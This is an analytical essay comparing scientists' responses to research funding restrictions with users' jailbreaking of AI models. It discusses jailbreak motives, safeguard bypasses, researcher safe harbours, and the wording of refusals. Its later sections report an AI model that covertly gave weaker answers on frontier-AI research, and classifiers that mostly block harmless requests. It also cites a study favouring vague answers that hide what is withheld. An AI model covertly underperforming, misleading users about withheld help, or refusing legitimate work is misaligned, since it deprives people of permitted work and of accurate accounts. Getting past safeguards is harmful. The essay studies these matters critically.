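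Furman and colleagues used publication and citation records to estimate what American scientists would have produced without the limits. Their method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in one group after a policy with the change in a similar group the policy did not affect. Suppose American output rose from 100 papers a year to 130 while the comparison group's output doubled. If American output would also have doubled without the policy, it would have reached 200, so it was 35 percent too low even though it grew. From the actual records, they estimated a shortfall of 35 to 40 percent.

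Furman and colleagues attribute the field's recovery after 2003 to researchers at elite American institutions and to those with partners abroad. They conclude that scientists respond strategically to funding restrictions. The limits therefore also changed who did the research, and presumably disadvantaged scientists at less wealthy universities who had no foreign partners.

Other studies question whether the United States fell behind. *Differential Impact of Science Policy on Subfields* (2014) compared the American share of papers on embryonic stem cells with its share of papers on RNA interference, a gene-silencing method that faced no such limits.

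| Period | US share of embryonic stem cell papers | US share of RNA interference papers |
|---|---|---|
| 1998–2001 | 22.22% | 47.44% |
| 2002–2005 | 29.67% | 39.38% |
| 2006–2008 | 30.84% | 34.37% |

The American share of stem cell papers rose after the limits began, while the share in the unrestricted field fell. That pattern is hard to reconcile with a large and lasting loss. But scientists first isolated human embryonic stem cells only in 1998, so the first row probably covers few papers, and a few more or fewer could change the percentage substantially. The second row also combines the weakest years with the start of the recovery. A temporary shortfall therefore fits the evidence better than a permanent decline or no effect.

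Replacement money probably helped. In 2004 California's voters approved $3 billion for stem cell research, and Douglas Melton's laboratory at Harvard announced 17 new cell lines created with private funding. *Scope and Impact of International Research in Human Pluripotent Stem Cells*, a 2012 study, found no decline in America's relative contribution, though it said the limits might have delayed research at first. It also noted that state funding had partly exceeded the NIH's in recent years. To the extent that voters or donors paid because the federal government would not, the restriction created new support for the work.

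### Why virologists complied

Virologists had fewer alternative sources of funding. HHS, which includes the NIH, pays for most gain-of-function research in the United States. A scientist who defied the 2014 pause would soon have had to ask the same agency for the next grant. Imperiale estimates that only about a dozen laboratories in the world do the riskiest kind of work, a handful of them American, so officials know whom to watch. The experiments also need secure facilities, trained staff and a university's approval. A scientist who did one in secret could not publish the results without revealing the violation.

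The 2026 policy adds explicit penalties. A violation can lead to the immediate loss of federal funding and a bar of up to five years on new federal funding for the life sciences. The government may also treat a scientist's violation as the university's, which gives the university a strong reason to police its own staff. The new board may audit up to a quarter of the declarations that a project is not dangerous. A laboratory that receives $500,000 a year in federal money would lose $2.5 million under a five-year bar. If the board audited a quarter of all declarations and caught every false one it audited, a false declaration would carry an expected cost of $625,000, and few single experiments are worth that much to a scientist.

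Fear of penalties cannot be the whole explanation, because the 2014 pause was formally voluntary for existing grants. Researchers could also seek exemptions to resume their work lawfully. Baric's field won some within two months, and a scientist with an application pending has a good reason not to antagonise its reviewers. Some virologists also accepted part of the case for control. Baric thought scientists should discuss the risks openly with the public, and Anice Lowen, a virologist at Emory University, pointed out that scientists would often be the first victims of an accident.

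Much of the evidence for compliance comes from what scientists told journalists, and anyone secretly continuing a paused experiment is unlikely to have admitted it. In the most prominent documented breach, EcoHealth Alliance, a nonprofit that passed NIH money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology for coronavirus research, failed to meet its reporting requirements. The government suspended its active NIH grants in May 2024 and proposed barring it from future funding. A congressional investigation had found no evidence that EcoHealth's research started the pandemic, and scientists still dispute whether any of the Wuhan work was gain-of-function research.

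### Where funding bans leak

The most obvious gap in the federal rules is privately funded research. In 2022 Boston University officials said a controversial coronavirus study there fell outside the rules because it was not federally funded, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Questions grow over rules governing risky pathogen research*. Lipsitch had argued in 2017 for extending the moratorium to privately funded experiments. The 2026 policy still does not prohibit them, and its drafters acknowledge that stopping them all would require legislation. But universities that receive federal money for the life sciences must now look for such work and report it every year. Private money may also be harder to find than it was for stem cells, which many patients hoped would lead to cures. California paid for stem cell research that the federal government would not fund, whereas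 Florida passed a law in 2023 to curtail gain-of-function studies.

A funding ban can also apply abroad, but only to work that the government pays for. American officials could stop Fouchier's experiments in the Netherlands because the United States funded them. They could not have stopped a Dutch laboratory using Dutch money. The 2026 policy goes further and prohibits federal funding for life sciences research in "countries of concern", but laboratories that lose this money no longer have to follow the conditions attached to it. The evidence that research has moved abroad is much weaker for pathogens than for stem cells. The anonymous COVID-19 researcher only wondered who would do the work if American-funded teams did not, and under what rules.

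A disputed definition can let work through without anyone breaking a rule. In 2016, while the pause was still in force, an NIH committee had to decide whether it applied to a proposal for coronavirus experiments in Wuhan. Members raised concerns but let the work go ahead without deeper checks, according to *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, an account by the campaign group U.S. Right to Know based on government emails. Uncertainty about the definition also stopped harmless work, as Pekosz and Schultz-Cherry found. Under the 2026 policy, scientists must make the first judgement about their own proposals, so optimistic scientists may declare their projects safe while cautious ones may drop theirs.

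### Did the pauses reduce risk?

Lipsitch and a co-author argued in 2014 that every such study carries a small but real risk of infecting a laboratory worker and starting a pandemic. They based this on records of how often laboratory staff catch the pathogens they handle. Several prominent virologists replied that the two had misread the data and exaggerated the danger.

The number of deaths a pause prevents depends on how risky the research is. If each project has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing a pandemic that kills a million people, stopping 11 projects for three years would prevent an expected 33 × 0.0001 × 1,000,000 = 3,300 deaths. If the chance is 1 in 10 million, the same pause would prevent about three. Both figures assume that all the work stops. If a quarter of the projects moved to laboratories five times as prone to accidents and the rest stopped, the total risk would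 be 25 percent higher than before the pause.

Supporters of the research say that pauses also lead to deaths. Kawaoka said the H5N1 studies had already shown that countries should stockpile bird flu vaccine. Matthew Frieman, who studied MERS at the University of Maryland, called October 2014 potentially the worst time for a pause, because people were still catching the disease. The exemptions kept that delay short. The tuberculosis projects suspended in 2025 have been on hold much longer, and pausing them does little to prevent a pandemic if tuberculosis was never likely to cause one.

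Lipsitch doubts that the most dangerous experiments bring much benefit. He points to a mutation that weakened a common flu strain in the laboratory but later gave the same strain an advantage as it evolved in nature. He thinks results from one strain may not apply well to another, and that flu evolves so fast that the results may be out of date by the time they appear.

In 2014 Fouchier predicted that quantifying the risks and benefits would be close to impossible, and that the outcome would still be "a judgment call by someone, somewhere." The government's advisers commissioned a 1,000-page assessment, but the 2017 review system still left the decision to officials and did not explicitly require that benefits outweigh risks. Lipsitch saw another weakness in the system's rule that scientists must show there is no safer way to answer their question. Only a dangerous experiment can settle whether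 a particular flu strain could easily become contagious, so a proposal to study that question will always pass the test.

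## Why people jailbreak AI models

Jailbreaking means getting an AI model to give output that its safeguards should prevent. It takes only an account and some spare time, and usually risks little more than the account, whereas a virologist who wanted to defy a funding ban would need a secure laboratory and a university's consent. People may jailbreak a model because the restriction itself attracts them, or because it happens to block something they want. If most are attracted by the restriction, stricter safeguards will attract more attempts, but if most want the blocked output, more precise safeguards would remove much of the reason to try.

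### The early enthusiasts

OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and people soon posted screenshots of answers it was not supposed to give. In December 2022 and January 2023, Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people who attacked language models in this way (*Summon a Demon and Bind It*, 2023). They first approached the most active participants in online discussions of jailbreaking, then asked each interviewee to suggest others. The group included professors, engineers, an artist and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm.

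Most of the jailbreakers did it in their own time because they enjoyed it. "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" one said. Another described spending an unplanned hour or two on trial and error. Some played games with a fixed goal, such as getting a model to explain how to raise the dead. One man couldn't get a model to write the fight scene he wanted, so he asked for a story in which the two characters discussed their feelings, which he found funnier.

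Inie and colleagues called jailbreaking "limit-seeking" because participants wanted to find a model's boundaries and sometimes cross them. They also called it red teaming, a military term for playing the enemy to expose weaknesses. One participant defined red teaming a model as getting it to do something its creators did not want, so for him the creators' objection was part of the activity.

Others worried about harm. One man feared that the head of OpenAI wrongly believed he had powerful AI under control, and wanted the public to see how quickly safeguards failed against a clever opponent. Another publicised a weakness so that developers would not build products that were vulnerable to it. The work also offered income and attention. Some participants did it for a living, one hoped to be hired to do it, and one had written a post about ChatGPT that reached about 100,000 people.

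All the interviewees denied any interest in doing harm or breaking the law. Inie and colleagues acknowledged that people were unlikely to confess to crimes in an interview. They also recruited people who shared jailbreaks openly, which would have missed most malicious users. A fraudster has good reason to keep a working jailbreak secret, since companies read the same forums and participants saw their methods stop working from one week to the next. The interviews are a good record of why people took up a public hobby when it was new, but they cannot show how many others had criminal motives.

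### A survey of ordinary users

By the summer of 2024, jailbreaking had spread well beyond enthusiasts. Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, screened 3,270 British adults and found that 36 percent used a chatbot at least once a week. Of the 906 weekly users whose full answers they analysed, 231, or about a quarter, had tried to make a chatbot produce something it had at first refused. If other weekly users did so at the same rate, about 9 percent of British adults had tried it.

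About two-thirds of the 351 respondents who remembered a chatbot intentionally refusing them tried to get round a refusal at least once, a much higher share than among all 906 respondents. The question covered any attempt to get a refused answer, including rewording a request that the chatbot had misunderstood, so the figure doesn't necessarily show widespread disobedience. One respondent had been writing a book with a gory scene. Another said the chatbot had misread the request and added, "I was doing nothing wrong". Grosse and Ebert wondered whether "exploring a new technology" might describe most cases better than "jailbreaking".

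| Motive | People | Share of the 231 |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring capabilities or boundaries | 129 | 56% |
| Fun or entertainment | 121 | 52% |
| Obtaining information | 120 | 52% |

The shares add up to more than 100 percent because 103 people gave more than one motive. About 32 percent of the men had tried to get past a refusal, compared with 16 percent of the women. Most of the interviewees were also men, which Inie and colleagues thought might reflect men's greater interest in tinkering with technology.

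The questionnaire did not list resentment as a motive. Its first draft listed only two motives, and volunteers who tested it suggested adding the exploration of boundaries. Respondents could write in their own reason, but only the writer and the person with the misread request did. This suggests that few respondents thought of themselves as angry, though people often choose from a list even when no option quite fits.

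### Which motives count as reactance

Curiosity about what a model can do is not reactance, because it doesn't depend on a threatened freedom and would continue if the company removed every safeguard. Wanting information is not reactance either. The writer wanted the gory scene before the chatbot refused to help, so the safeguard failed to deter the writer but did not provoke any defiance. A search for information becomes reactance only if the refusal makes people want the answer more, or annoys them enough that they persist after they no longer need it.

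Fun is harder to classify. People who enjoy beating the safeguard do the forbidden thing because it is forbidden, which is literally defiance, but they needn't be angry about the restriction. The man who wanted a fight scene happily accepted something else, whereas reactance should have made the fight more appealing. Exploring boundaries could be either curiosity or defiance. The survey put boundaries and capabilities in the same answer, so its results don't show how many of the 129 cared about the prohibition at all.

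Another reason to expect little reactance among the early enthusiasts is that ChatGPT had safeguards from the start. Its first users had not lost anything, unless they were used to less restricted models or felt entitled to information they could find elsewhere. Reactance should be more common when a company tightens the safeguards on a product people already rely on.

Whether safeguards backfire depends on how many people get harmful answers. The number of jailbreak attempts can't settle this, because without safeguards there would be nothing to jailbreak. Suppose 1,000 people would ask an unprotected model for dangerous instructions and receive them. Adding a safeguard attracts another 500 people who try to break it for fun, but only 5 percent of the 1,500 succeed. Then 75 people get the instructions, over 90 percent fewer than without the safeguard.

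One person who publishes a working jailbreak can raise the success rate for everyone. But the company that runs the model can block the jailbreak, whereas the film studios could not recall copies of DeCSS. The company can't block it on copies of the model that people download and run themselves.

### Why companies block harmless requests

In June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use, could find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The public version, Fable 5, came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic set these to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a jailbreak that got slightly past the boundary would reach only harmless material. The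 company made this safety margin much larger than in any earlier release, knowing that it would frustrate users.

People who do legitimate security work feel much of that frustration. A defender looking for vulnerabilities in her own company's software may send the same request as an attacker, and so may an analyst taking apart a suspicious program to learn what it does. Fable 5's classifiers blocked such ambiguous requests as well as clearly harmful ones.

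Researchers at Amazon soon found a way round the safeguards, which led the US government to impose export controls on both models for 18 days. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported method more than 99 percent of the time but also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. By Anthropic's own account, the bypass had exposed only routine defensive work, and weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. The fix therefore inconvenienced legitimate users to block a jailbreak that offered attackers little. Anthropic would reply that the bypass was minor because the safety margin had worked.

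Even an accurate filter will mostly stop innocent people if harmful requests are rare. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) cites a small test in which filters built with Nvidia's software blocked 97 to 99 percent of harmful requests and 2 to 5 percent of helpful ones. If 100 of every 100,000 requests are harmful, a filter that blocks 98 percent of those and 3 percent of the rest will stop 98 harmful requests and 2,997 harmless ones. About 97 percent of the blocked requests will be harmless.

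A professional who keeps running into such a filter fits Brehm's theory better than most of the hobbyists do. She can no longer do something that matters to her work, and she thinks the refusal is a mistake. Anthropic softened the loss by telling users when it had blocked a request and passing the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. If the older model's answer is good enough, users have less reason to try to bypass the safeguard.

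### Jailbreaking with permission

People can lose their accounts for trying to get past an AI model's safeguards, even though others do the same thing as part of their job. In July 2023 leading AI companies promised at the White House to encourage outsiders to find and report flaws in their systems. Congress then told the Defense Department to create a bug bounty programme, which rewards people for reporting flaws, for the AI models it was adopting. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) complained that few of the companies had kept their promise. They also wanted Congress to extend the military programme, which covered security vulnerabilities but not other unsafe behaviour.

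On 30 June 2026 Anthropic announced a programme for researchers to report possible jailbreaks of Fable 5 related to cyberattacks. They could submit them through HackerOne, a platform companies use to receive reports of security flaws. Anthropic was also drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Under the draft, a jailbreak's severity depended on how much capability it gave an attacker, how many tasks it worked for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it was to find. Posting a jailbreak online would therefore make it more severe, which gives companies a clear reason to prefer private reports.

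Whether researchers share that preference probably depends on their motives. People who want a job in the field, or who want the company to fix the flaw, lose little by reporting the flaw privately. People who post jailbreaks for an audience would have to give that audience up. The man who wanted to show the public that OpenAI did not have its models under control could not have done so by telling only OpenAI. A reporting channel is also no use to someone who wants the answer that the chatbot refused to give.

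The number of submissions to a reporting channel would not show whether it had changed where people report their findings, because some of those who use it would otherwise have emailed the company or told nobody. The Amazon researchers' report reached the US government before the HackerOne programme existed. A better test would compare public and private reports before and after a channel opened, ideally alongside those for a similar model whose maker had not opened one.

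Vetted access goes further by giving approved users a model with fewer safeguards, which removes much of their reason to jailbreak. Anthropic first offered Mythos 5 to a small group of partners for defensive work. In late June the government cleared it for about 100 named American organisations, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on security research. Its next issue (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had also been placed under government-controlled access. Such lists don't help independent researchers who aren't on them. Klyman and colleagues made a similar complaint about AI safety research in 2024, when much of it came from laboratories with direct connections to the companies they were assessing.

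### The call for a safe harbour

In March 2024, independent researchers asked AI companies for protection. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposed that companies make two commitments. The first, a legal safe harbour, was a promise not to take legal action over research done in good faith and in the public interest, provided the researchers followed established practices for disclosing flaws. The second, a technical safe harbour, was a promise not to close researchers' accounts for doing such research. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in support.

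The second commitment may matter more in practice. A researcher who loses an account also loses access for every other project that depends on it, so even a small chance of suspension can deter her. One team left Baidu's chatbot Ernie out of its main jailbreaking study, partly because repeated failed attempts led to suspension and partly because Ernie worked best in Chinese. Another researcher reported that Midjourney, an image generator, could reproduce copyrighted material. The company banned him twice, but he opened two more accounts and finished the project. He had started the work before the bans, so he was persisting with it, though the bans may well have annoyed him.

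Klyman and colleagues report that some companies liked the idea of a safe harbour, but that many of the companies' lawyers were cautious. Several companies said they would not change their policies until the government made them.

Klyman and colleagues also argued that more safety testing would bring no additional risk, because foreign adversaries would find the flaws anyway. That seems too strong, since publishing a jailbreak can help people who would never have found it themselves. One early enthusiast recalled a complaint that he was creating a new craze by publicising jailbreaks. The proposal partly meets this objection by protecting only those who disclose flaws responsibly, but someone still has to decide who is acting in good faith. Longpre and colleagues thought it essential that companies not have sole discretion, which Meta and Anthropic then reserved for themselves. A company might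 reasonably worry that anyone it caught extracting dangerous information would claim to be a researcher.

### The petition to the Copyright Office

Researchers also sought protection from section 1201 of the DMCA, the law used against DeCSS. Jonathan Weiss petitioned the US Copyright Office for an exemption to study bias in generative AI models. Other supporters asked for a wider exemption covering research into discrimination, harmful output and other failures of "trustworthiness". The existing exemption for security research might not protect someone who showed that a model produced racist or sexual content.

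The petition had influential support. Senator Mark Warner and the Justice Department's computer crime section endorsed an exemption, and the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency was willing to support one modelled on the security exemption, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*. The Hacking Policy Council's *Ex Parte Letter Class 4 HPC and Joint Academic Researchers* (2024) cited the number of people who had signed the open letter as evidence of a probable chilling effect. The signatures showed widespread concern but did not measure how much research people had abandoned.

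The opponents included DVD CCA, which had sued over DeCSS more than two decades earlier, and the body that licensed AACS, whose key users had posted en masse on Digg. They warned that a broad exemption could cover DVD and Blu-ray players with built-in AI. Other copyright owners argued that the real obstacle was the companies' terms of service, which the Copyright Office had no power to change.

The Office largely accepted that last argument and rejected the petition in October 2024. It thought the research probably did not infringe copyright, but found that section 1201 of the DMCA was not the obstacle to it. The team that tested Ernie, for example, had not said that fear of the DMCA deterred it. Companies could suspend researchers' accounts even if the DMCA permitted their work, and the Office quoted Longpre and colleagues' admission that legal protection would not prevent this.

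The Office also doubted that the research involved circumvention. Most district courts had held that logging in with valid credentials is not circumvention, even if the user breaks the terms of service. Safeguards did not control access in the statute's sense, since many prompts pass through them without any special key or process. A jailbreak prompt also did not appear to disable or bypass anything, because the system handles it like any other prompt.

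This made the refusal less of a defeat than it looked. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy welcomed the reasoning in *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, because it implied that common methods of AI research do not violate section 1201. A court could still disagree, and researchers could face claims under other laws, such as the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Suzy Wilson of the Copyright Office said the decision was "not a statement by us regarding the underlying policy", according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). The Office suggested that Congress or another agency might be better placed to act.

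The next review is under way. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) sorts the requests for new or wider exemptions into ten classes. Supporters have until 7 December 2026 to submit evidence, opponents have until 22 February 2027, and replies are due a month later. Renewed exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030, so any new one would probably start at the same time. A new exemption would cover only section 1201, so AI companies could still close a researcher's account.

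## How wording and openness affect the reaction

AI companies can restrict their users whatever the Copyright Office decides, and they choose whether and how to tell them. Funders and governments make similar choices. Rewording an announcement is much easier than changing a rule, so it matters how much of the anger depends on presentation.

### "Should not" and "should"

In five studies published in 2021, a team of British psychologists tested whether people react differently to being told to drink within the recommended limit than to being told not to drink more than the limit. Both instructions allow the same amount of alcohol. Participants imagined receiving such advice, usually from a doctor, and rated their reaction from 1 to 7. Most questions were about irritation and resistance, but in several studies the psychologists also asked whether participants would feel like doing the opposite,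 a question the usual reactance questionnaire leaves out.

| Subject of the advice | Participants | What they rated | "Should not" | "Should" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time on the internet | 71 | Reactance | 4.37 | 3.63 |
| Alcohol | 111 | Likelihood of following the advice | 3.03 | 3.44 |
| Alcohol | 38 | Reactance | 4.18 | 3.27 |
| A health habit they chose themselves | 83 | Reactance | 4.47 | 3.11 |
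| Red meat | 247 | Reactance (control group only) | 3.91 | 3.35 |

The "should not" wording did worse every time, with standardised effects on reactance of 0.64, 0.83 and 1.00 in the first, third and fourth studies. Small studies tend to overestimate effects, and Li and Shi's meta-analysis implies that threatening language has an effect of only about 0.4 on anger. The study with 38 students assigned the wording by class, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

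The largest effect may be partly due to the study's wording. Participants named something they should or should not do for their health, then imagined a doctor telling them to "carry out the action". Anyone who had written "smoke" as something they should not do could have imagined a doctor telling them to smoke. Many probably understood that the doctor was telling them not to, because the "should not" group reported a stronger moral obligation to carry out the action, and few people feel obliged to smoke. But even a few people taking the instruction literally would have widened the gap between the groups.

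In two of the studies, participants also rated how fair, legitimate and reasonable the advice was. They rated "should not" advice lower, and once the psychologists controlled for these ratings, the wording no longer predicted reactance. The psychologists concluded that negative wording provokes people because it seems less legitimate. The cause could also run the other way, since people who are already irritated may call the advice unfair. The ratings also cover only a single piece of advice, and people can resent advice without doubting a doctor's right to give it.

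In the red meat study, half the participants first wrote about the value that mattered most to them, an exercise psychologists call self-affirmation. Among them, the difference between the two wordings disappeared. People may resent "should not" partly because it implies that they can't be trusted to decide sensibly. An agency might therefore provoke less defiance if it acknowledged scientists' safety record before restricting them, though this is a guess.

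Only one result in this line of work concerns what people did afterward. In a 2018 experiment by some of the same psychologists, heavy drinkers who read a "should not" message reported drinking more a week later than those who read a "should" message. This doesn't prove that the "should not" message increased drinking, because the comparison was with another message rather than with no message. The psychologists also didn't measure reactance, so they could only suggest it as the reason for the difference.

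Some research rules could use the gentler, positive wording. "Run these experiments only in a high-containment laboratory" permits the same work as "do not run these experiments outside a high-containment laboratory". A rule that forbids the experiments everywhere can be worded positively only if it directs scientists to other work.

### Reminders of choice

Another way to soften a request is to add that the listener is free to refuse. The communication researcher Christopher Carpenter pooled the experiments on this "but you are free" technique in 2013 and found that it generally made people more likely to agree, though the effect was weaker when they could put off the decision. Carpenter and Pascual later compared the technique with direct and polite requests. *Polite But Boring?* (Cox, Wester and van Berkel, 2026) reports that people found it less threatening than either and complied more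 often.

A ban can't honestly include a reminder that people are free to refuse, because it rules out refusal. Weaker restrictions sometimes can. The stem cell limits of 2001, for example, left American scientists free to use private money, and a funding agency could say so in its first paragraph. Even then, the evidence applies only loosely, because most requests in these experiments were for small favours that took a moment, whereas a scientist has to observe a funding condition for years.

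Politeness is easier to add to a ban. Cox and colleagues had 158 people imagine that they were planning something unwise, such as ordering a large pizza against dietary advice, and tell a chatbot about it. One version of the chatbot told them directly that they should not do it and should do something else instead. Another respectfully suggested an alternative. The direct version provoked more reactance and left people less inclined to follow its advice, but participants found the polite one dull. Because the direct version contained both a "should not" and a "should", the experiment can't show which of them annoyed people.

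The same paper cites an experiment on refusing a friend's request. Softer words such as "could" made the refusal sound more polite but did not necessarily stop people from asking again. Scientists could likewise resent a gently worded ban less but apply for exemptions just as often.

### How people rate an AI model's refusals

AI models often refuse requests, so researchers can easily vary the wording of a refusal. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 480 Americans to each rate eight answers to requests that might or might not be innocent. For example, a participant might ask for classic jokes while playing either a humorist compiling a coffee-table book or someone who wanted to use the jokes against a group of people. Participants rated qualities such as how helpful and how frustrating the answers were.

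The answers came in five styles: a flat refusal, a refusal with a reason, a suggestion of a safer topic, a deliberately vague answer that looked cooperative and didn't disclose that anything was withheld, and a full answer.

Participants liked full answers best, even when they were playing someone malicious, and flat refusals least. Adding a reason or an alternative to a refusal helped somewhat, but vague answers did much better, lowering positive ratings less than half as much as flat refusals did. Zheng and colleagues recommend vague answers as a general approach to designing safeguards. However, nothing in these answers showed that the vagueness was intentional, and participants might have felt differently had they known that the system was withholding something.

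Stated reasons also work less well when refusals are common. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, gave 599 Americans 18 questions with an AI system's responses. Depending on the group, the system declined to answer none, two or four of the questions, with or without a reason. Participants rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5.

| Refusals out of 18 | Satisfaction without a reason | Satisfaction with a reason |
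|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.23 | 1.91 |
| 4 | 1.24 | 1.41 |

The improvement was statistically significant only when refusals were rare, and even then the score stayed near the bottom of the scale. Participants were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, although they recognised that the false answers were less accurate than the true ones. They also did not take refusals as a sign of care, and rated the system's other answers as no more accurate than those of a system that never refused.

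The refusals in this experiment cited insufficient or conflicting information. A safety refusal is more personal because it implies that the user might do harm with the answer, so a stated reason could soothe some people and insult others. Researchers who already know the arguments for a restriction may also gain little from hearing them again.

Neither experiment measured whether people comply with a refusal. Participants saw answers written in advance, so they had no chance to reword a refused request or look up a jailbreak, and few of them needed the information. Someone pleased with a vague answer may keep asking until they get the details, and someone furious at a flat refusal may give up. A company that chose its refusal style by user satisfaction alone could pick the one that is easiest to get around.

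### The hidden limits in Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which did something similar to the vague answers, and this time the users knew about it. Fable notified users when it blocked a request about cybersecurity or biology, but Anthropic's system card, the 319-page safety document published with the model, stated that its safeguards on AI development would "not be visible to the user".

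Willison (2026) reproduced the passage in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. The limits applied to requests about building frontier language models, such as how to process training data, spread training over many machines, or design the chips. Fable would still answer, but less capably. Anthropic could weaken an answer by altering the user's prompt, pushing the model's internal activity in a chosen direction, or retraining a small part of the model. Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, from fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations.

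Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains why the company set the limits. Anthropic worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards, though it was uncertain how severe that risk was. Its terms of service already forbade customers to use Claude to develop competing models. But a contract does little to restrain the developers most willing to break it, and Anthropic also wanted a technical barrier.

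The same document describes the model as still well below Anthropic's own engineers at automated AI research. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, asked in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* why the company would keep rivals from using a model that wasn't good enough to count as a danger under its own policy. His partial answer was that a model that can't replace an engineer can still speed up many small, well-defined tasks, and the time saved adds up.

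Anthropic explained the secrecy only after abandoning it. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes the explanation and the company's admission that the secrecy had been "the wrong tradeoff". According to Anthropic, a user who sees every block can reword a request until the notice stops appearing, and so find the exact boundary. A visible safeguard has to withstand this probing, which takes time to get right. A hidden one can be much narrower, so the company could release the model quickly and block very few innocent requests.

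*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that researchers began objecting within hours of the release. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, called the loss of access "appalling" and Anthropic "anti-science, and therefore anti-progress and anti-safety". Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, wrote that the company had "chosen the opposite of the safe path", because it would use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging anyone else who tried. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the "secret sabotage" would strengthen the argument that AI safety is hype to justify monopolies. Behnam Neyshabur, who had helped lead Anthropic's own work on an AI scientist, also objected.

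By the next day Anthropic had apologised and promised to make the limits visible. Fable would now pass these requests to Opus 4.8 and notify the user, as it did for cybersecurity and biology. The company warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the new classifiers.

### Secrecy, the restriction and the motive

Fable's other safeguards offer a rough comparison. They were visible from the start and interrupted far more people, though Anthropic reported only that fewer than 5 percent of sessions had a fallback. They drew much milder complaints. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Lambert wrote that the cybersecurity and biology filters could be frustrating but were within Anthropic's power and "intellectually consistent". He asked why the company had not used a classifier for AI research too. For him, at least, secrecy seems to have been a large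 part of the objection.

The comparison isn't a fair test, because the limits that were hidden also affected the people most likely to write about them. AI researchers often discuss new models in public, and this restriction concerned their own work. A biologist whose question about a virus went to Opus 4.8 lost just as much but probably had fewer followers.

The reversal allows a second comparison because it removed the secrecy but kept the restriction. In a note added to his essay on 11 June, Lambert praised the quick change but said it did "not fully address the trust that has been broken". Willison, who had already called the justification "pretty science-fiction", welcomed the end of the invisible limits but said Anthropic would do much better to drop this category of refusals entirely. Mowshowitz considered the matter mostly solved and defended the visible version. Better disclosure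 won over some critics, but not those who objected to the limits themselves. The apology arrived together with the change, so nobody can tell how much each contributed, and a handful of prominent writers may not represent their field.

Disclosure also did little to reduce the suspicion that Anthropic was protecting its business. The company had confidentially filed to go public just over a week before the release. Lambert thought the measure looked far more like a way to keep a competitive lead than a safety policy. His suspicion is hard to confirm or refute, because a company would block the same requests whether it was worried about its rivals' safeguards or their sales. Mowshowitz suspected that Anthropic had both motives and considered both legitimate.

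He criticized the secrecy much more strongly, even though he understood the technical case for it. Anthropic had counted the requests the limits would change but overlooked the requests users would worry about. If users came to doubt 3 percent of Fable's answers, the hidden limits would cause more trouble than a visible limit ten times as broad. Users would doubt 300 of every 10,000 answers, and the hidden limits would have weakened at most three of those. The visible limit would send 30 requests to the older model, but nobody would need to wonder about the other 9,970.

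Some of the suspicion went beyond the facts. Many people on Twitter were confident that the true rate was much higher than 0.03 percent. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* reported that the model's documentation had not disclosed the restriction, although critics had found it in the system card. But a disclosure on one page out of 319 is easy to mistake for concealment. The worry about spoiled answers was also reasonable, since Anthropic acknowledges that early prototypes of the hidden safeguards had caused repeated failures of reasoning.

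In Anthropic's defence, Mowshowitz pointed out that every AI company trains its models to avoid certain outputs, usually without telling users when this affects an answer. These limits may differ in degree, because they singled out people by the work they were doing and gave them a worse product for the same price, whereas ordinary training shapes how a model treats everyone.

Visible limits also have a practical advantage because users can show the company its mistakes. People posted screenshots of needless downgrades from the first day. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August Anthropic cut Fable's biology blocks by about 85 percent to reduce false positives, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology. A researcher who suspected a hidden limit would have had only a disappointing answer to show as evidence.

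### What researchers did afterwards

The critics protested, and the protest worked. There is much less evidence that the episode changed what they built or which models they used. Lambert wrote that Anthropic's actions had "galvanized" his peers who build open models (models whose weights anyone can download), but they were already building them. Anger may have made them work harder, but he offered no figures, and Nvidia's flagship open model, which he cited as part of the same rallying point, had come out the week before. He also wrote that he could not trust Fable for his own work, but that does not mean he had stopped using it.

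The reaction may also have done political harm. Ball thought it was reviving the coalition that had fought SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. If so, researchers who never tried to get round Fable's limits could still show reactance indirectly, by opposing the next proposed regulation out of anger.

Figures on who used Fable in June would not establish whether researchers left in protest. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* records that Anthropic suspended access to the model on 12 June, three days after its release, because of a US government export-control order. Everyone who depended on Fable then had to use something else, including people who had never heard of the hidden limits.

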